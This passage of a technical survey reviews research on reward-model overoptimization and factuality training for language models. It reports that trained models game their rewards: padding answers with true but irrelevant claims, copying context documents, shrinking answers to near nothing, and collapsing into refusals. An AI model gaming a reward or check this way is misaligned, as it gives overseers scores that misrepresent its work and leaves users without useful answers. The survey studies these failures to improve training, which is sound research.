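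where *α* reflects the early gain and *β* how fast it erodes. Both constants depend on the method and the reward model. With invented values of *α* = 1 and *β* = 0.25, the best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = *α*/2*β* = 2, which means choosing from about 150 answers. It returns to zero at *d* = 4, which would take about 24 million. The researchers chose the best-of-*n* formula from data up to *n* = 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

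One test question was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" Out of 10 answers, the small reward model scored "A sponge" highest. Out of 100, it scored a sentence about tornadoes highest, at 0.90, while the gold model gave that sentence −0.34. Scores on single questions vary erratically like this, and the smooth curves appear only when scores are averaged across questions.

The labels contained no random error, since they always favored the answer that the gold model scored higher. Gao and colleagues mainly blame the decline on text unlike the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, the reward model would keep scoring longer answers higher past the point where length helps. Larger reward models and more labels reduced the problem, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than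 chance. A penalty for moving away from the original model only had the same effect as stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this may depend on their settings.

These curves don't measure mistakes in the scoring procedure itself. The gold model stands in for the labelers, so a decline in the gold score shows only that the reward model has stopped predicting their labels. If labelers wrongly accept "Gustave Eiffel designed it alone", a reward model that predicts their labels perfectly will give the sentence a high score, and so will the gold model.

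Later work found similar limits in direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits DPO and related methods when GPT-4's preferences replace gold scores. Correcting for length did not stop the decline and may have made it worse.

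*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also accounts for the amount of data. With *M* comparisons and a limit *K* on the KL divergence from the original model, performance grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*). Once *K* reaches about log *M*, moving further from the original model stops helping because the labels provide no more information. Taken at face value, this formula implies that going from 10,000 to 100,000 comparisons would raise the attainable gain by only about 12%.

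### Best-of-64 against reinforcement learning in WebGPT

WebGPT used the same kind of reward model both to choose the best of several answers and to train a model by reinforcement learning. Both methods started from a model trained only to imitate people's browsing. People preferred the best of 64 answers from this model to a single one 68% of the time, and preferred answers from the model trained by reinforcement learning 58% of the time. On the Bradley–Terry scale, these are gains of 0.75 and 0.32, so reinforcement learning produced less than half the improvement. Combining the two methods brought little further benefit.

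*WebGPT* offers several possible reasons. Writing 64 answers uses more computing power per question and lets the system visit many more websites, then evaluate what it found with hindsight. Reinforcement learning also needs careful tuning. The reward model was trained mostly on answers from the imitating version and from best-of-*n* selection, so it may have been more likely to overrate the text that reinforcement learning produced. The last reason fits Gao and colleagues' account of the decline.

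The reward model had learned to predict this kind of preference, so the 68% is not a test of the procedure. Two other results are closer to a test of it. The contractors preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to Reddit's highest-voted answers 69% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, people judged 75% of WebGPT's answers true and 54% both true and informative. GPT-3 scored lower on both measures, so WebGPT's advantage in truthfulness did not come from giving less informative answers. But GPT-3 could not browse, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from selection.

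### Training on claim-level scores

A method that splits text into claims can supply preferences without any labelers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, had Llama models write several answers to each prompt, scored them with the automatic version of FActScore, and preferred the higher-scoring answer in every pair. Ten biographies of one person give 45 pairs. They then trained the model with DPO, which for a preferred answer *w* and a rejected one *l* minimizes

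−log *σ*(*γ* log[*π*(*w*)/*π*₀(*w*)] − *γ* log[*π*(*l*)/*π*₀(*l*)]).

Here *π* is an answer's probability under the model being trained, *π*₀ its probability under the original model, *σ* the logistic function and *γ* a constant. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one.

A second version needed no reference text. It turned each claim into a question, had a model answer it 20 times, and used the share of the most common answer as the claim's score. This rewards claims on which the model's answers agree, so an error the model makes consistently would score well. Only the FActScore version produced more correct statements and fewer incorrect ones on both biographies and medical questions.

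Tian and colleagues report that their model's error rate was 58% lower than that of Llama-2-chat, Meta's standard chat version, on biographies and 40% lower on medical questions. They counted errors with FActScore, which they had also used to generate training preferences. GPT-3.5 judged nearly all the facts in the biographies relevant, which rules out gaming the score by adding irrelevant facts, but this check does not detect errors that FActScore misses.

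*FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) found that standard methods for teaching a model to follow instructions often increase false claims, partly because they train it on facts it doesn't know. For factual requests, FLAME instead trains the model on its own answers, then uses direct preference optimization (DPO) to favor answers with higher factual precision. For other requests, it chooses the preferred answers using a reward for following instructions.

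Lin and colleagues reported that FLAME improved accuracy with no loss of instruction-following. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the training and confirmed only the accuracy gain. FActScore on biographies was 54.2, above the published 47.9. But a judge model preferred FLAME's answers to those of a conventionally trained model only 37.7% of the time, compared with a published 51.2%. The original reward models were unavailable and the original judge had been retired, so the substitutes may explain some of the gap.

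DPO also compares whole answers, and the better of two answers can still contain false sentences. If the example passage were preferred to a worse one, training would make the false claim "Gustave Eiffel designed it alone" more probable along with the correct height. *Mask-DPO* (2025) labels each sentence as correct or incorrect and trains only on the correct sentences of the preferred answer and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one.

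### Precise answers to a different question

In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning on claim-level scores to improve models that reason at length before answering. Without this training, such models were often less accurate than their ordinary counterparts. DeepSeek-R1, for example, averaged 44.7% precision on six tests of long answers, compared with 55.0% for DeepSeek-V3.

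Researchers, most of them at Meta, scored answers with VeriScore, which checks claims by web search. They cut its scoring time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds so that it could run during training. But the model learned to score well without answering better. When asked who Leon Wildes was, it described him as an immigration attorney, added that details of his work were not readily available, and then gave a long series of correct facts about immigration law.

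Their remedy was a reward with three terms. For an answer with *F* supported claims out of *T*, it is

*F*/(*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μ* × (1 if a judge model prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0),

where *λ* and *μ* are now the weights of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format gets −1. The example passage, with two supported claims out of four, gets 0.40 from the first term. The single sentence "It is about 330 metres tall" gets 0.50, and adding the sentence about the World's Fair raises that to 0.67. The extra 1 in the denominator therefore already favors detail, even when *λ* is 0.

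Chen, Kulikov and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B with different combinations. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answers to the original's.

| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
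| All three, small weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, larger weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

In the second and third rows, the answers contained more supported claims, and a larger share of their claims were supported. GPT-4o still judged them worse, because the model had added general statements that did not address the question. Adding the relevance term fixed this and lowered precision by less than 2 points.

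The paper also warns that rewarding precision makes models say less. This happened in an earlier stage, when the researchers trained the model to imitate its own most precise answers. Precision rose to 55.9%, but supported claims fell from 23.5 to 17.5 per answer. It did not happen in this table when the reward was precision alone, probably because of the extra 1.

The final tests used the original VeriScore software, with different models to extract and check the claims and GPT-4o in place of the smaller judge used in training. These changes make it less likely that the trained model merely exploited the quirks of one checker. But the tests still followed the VeriScore procedure and, because of the cost, no people checked the answers.

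Other projects have added different terms to the reward. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* rewards general quality and correct format and penalizes excessive length. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) lists what a good answer to each question should cover and rewards coverage. For "Who designed the Eiffel Tower?", the list could include Nouguier and Koechlin, so a model couldn't score well by avoiding the subject.

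*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) subtracts *ε* for every claim, so a supported claim scores 1 − *ε* and an unsupported one scores −*ε*. As with the confidence threshold for SimpleQA, including a claim raises the expected score only if its probability *q* of being supported is greater than *ε*. With *ε* = 0.5, the example passage scores 0, and its two supported sentences alone would score 1.

*Baichuan-M3* (2026), a developer's report on a medical model, describes similar trouble with simply subtracting a penalty for false claims. The developers weighted claims to limit the effect of redundant ones and made the penalty depend on how well the answer did its medical task.

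When the context includes a document, a model can also raise its score by copying it. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) reports that models exploit faithfulness rewards this way and that common defenses shift the problem without solving it. A model that pastes in the invented guidebook's sentence about the tower gets a perfect score for support, even if the sentence doesn't answer the user's question.

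### All-or-nothing rewards

Chen, Asai and colleagues (2025), in *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, took a simpler approach. Their judge model compares the whole answer with passages retrieved from the web. The reward is 0 if the passages contradict anything in the answer and 1 otherwise.

As in FACTS Grounding, padding an answer with true statements does not raise its score. If a retrieved passage names the engineers, the example passage scores 0 as long as it contains the claim that Eiffel worked alone. The rule is more lenient about the claim "Parisians loved it from the start", which fails only if a passage on the artists' protest is retrieved and the judge sees a contradiction.

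They trained Qwen3-8B with several rewards:

| Training | Incorrect claims in long answers | Incorrect short answers | AlpacaEval score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.9% | 60.6% | 54.7 |
| DPO with VeriScore preferences | 53.4% | 57.2% | 53.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, overall quality | 65.4% | 58.4% | 55.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, VeriScore | 40.6% | 42.3% | 42.2 |
| Reinforcement learning, all-or-nothing | 37.5% | 27.6% | 53.9 |

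AlpacaEval measures usefulness by having a judge model compare answers to everyday requests. Rewarding overall quality made the model slightly less accurate in long answers, which suggests that a general judge cannot replace fact-checking. With the all-or-nothing reward, biographies shrank from 30.0 claims to 13.6, but correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6.

The accuracy results are unusually convincing because the tests differed from the training target. For long answers, OpenAI models split the text into claims and checked each one, which is closer to VeriScore than to the all-or-nothing reward. Short answers were graded against an answer key.

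The evidence on usefulness is weaker. The researchers stopped training if any usefulness benchmark fell by more than 10%, so the final model was unlikely to show a large loss. The VeriScore version lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule may not have applied to it in the same way. It also seems to have lacked the relevance term that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues had found necessary. The comparison therefore doesn't show that an all-or-nothing reward beats a graded one with its safeguards.

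A model can earn the all-or-nothing reward by writing almost nothing, since such an answer contradicts nothing. Only a penalty for KL divergence from the original model discouraged this. In one test with a weak penalty, the model wrote very short, uninformative answers, and tripling the penalty prevented this. This result need not conflict with Gao and colleagues' finding that the penalty works like stopping early, because stopping early is useful if training would otherwise go too far.

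Training seems to succeed only when the judge checks the whole answer and gives no partial credit. The answers still became less useful when the researchers turned VeriScore into a pass-or-fail grade with a cutoff of 0.5. When they kept the whole-answer check but asked for a rating from 0 to 10, the model exploited the judge's bias toward certain styles.

*Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) also supports graded rewards. It points out that right-or-wrong rewards make training updates erratic, and it adds scores for the factual accuracy of each reasoning step. If each of 40 claims in a long answer has a 90% chance of passing, only 1.5% of such answers pass completely and earn a right-or-wrong reward. In 89% of groups of eight, every answer would fail, leaving GRPO nothing to learn from. Checking only for contradictions with retrieved passages reduces this problem by making failures rarer.

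### Rewards for admitting ignorance

In short answers, the all-or-nothing reward gives "I don't know" the same 1 point as a correct answer. In SimpleQA's terms, this is a confidence threshold of 100%, so a model that maximized only this reward would decline every question on which its confidence was below 100%.

The KL penalty changes this because, in theory, the best policy under the penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to *π*₀e^(reward/*β*), where *β* is now the strength of the penalty. Correct answers and abstentions have equal rewards, so training removes wrong answers without changing the ratio of correct answers to abstentions. If a model answered a training question correctly 20% of the time, answered wrongly 70% of the time and abstained 10% of the time, it would end up answering correctly two thirds of the time and abstaining the rest. On a new question, the model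 has to judge whether it knows the answer.

Qwen3-8B apparently learned, to some extent, to abstain when it was likely to be wrong. On PopQA, which asks about entities of varying popularity, it abstained on 55.2% of questions after training. Calculated from the published figures, correct answers fell from about 20% to 18% of all questions, and wrong ones from 71% to 27%. The model lost one correct answer for roughly every 18 wrong ones it avoided. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, it lost one for about every five wrong ones avoided. When the researchers told it to guess, it was as accurate as before training, so it had not lost the ability to answer.

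KnowRL, another method, gives 2 points for a correct answer, 1 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. If the model has probability *q* of being right, answering scores 3*q* − 1 on average, so it beats abstaining only if *q* is above two thirds. When *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* repeated the training, every run that used the published code's learning rate or skipped the initial stage of imitating examples collapsed into refusals. The model released by KnowRL's developers improved on SimpleQA from 2.0 to 5.7, but it declined most of the questions and the metric ignored those, so the score could rise without the model answering more questions correctly.

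### Five methods under one test

The same paper, from October 2026, trained Llama-3.1-8B with each of five methods and tested them all the same way. FactGRPO is the method of Chen, Kulikov and colleagues. FactAlign learns from answers and sentences labeled as desirable or undesirable, and FAITH adds to the prompt an estimate of whether the model knows the answer.

| Method | Precision in biographies | Supported claims per biography | Correct on TruthfulQA |
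|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 35.1% | 12.0 | 41.6% |
| FLAME | 33.8% | 10.6 | 42.4% |
| FactAlign | 34.3% | 11.7 | 43.5% |
| KnowRL | 28.1% | 11.3 | 40.3% |
| FactGRPO | 34.2% | 10.1 | 23.1% |
| FAITH | 37.4% | 0.4 | 17.0% |

FAITH had the highest precision because its biographies contained almost no information. Its developers had trained it toward the short answers in question-answering datasets, so its biographies were short too. The only other significant improvement on these tests was a gain of 0.017 in FactGRPO's F1@K on biographies, measured after a judge model had removed irrelevant claims.

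These results don't refute the original papers, because the researchers ran each method only once, with small training budgets, and gave FactGRPO a tenth of its published training. Some methods hardly improved on their own training targets, which is a different failure from raising the score by gaming it. FLAME's reward, for example, was higher for the untrained model's answers than for those of the model trained with FLAME.

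The paper finds that a model could game FactGRPO's reward by adding true but irrelevant claims, which raise the reward. Such claims appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies and in up to 46% of those from the other methods that wrote long answers. This short run gives no evidence that training made such claims more common.

Two of the researchers also judged 300 claims themselves to check the grader. VeriScore matched their consensus on 84% of them, with a kappa of 0.65. Where the two researchers agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A model trained on these verdicts would often lose credit for claims that the evidence supports. The choice of evidence mattered even more. Checking the biographies against each subject's Wikipedia article instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers,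 and changed their ranking.
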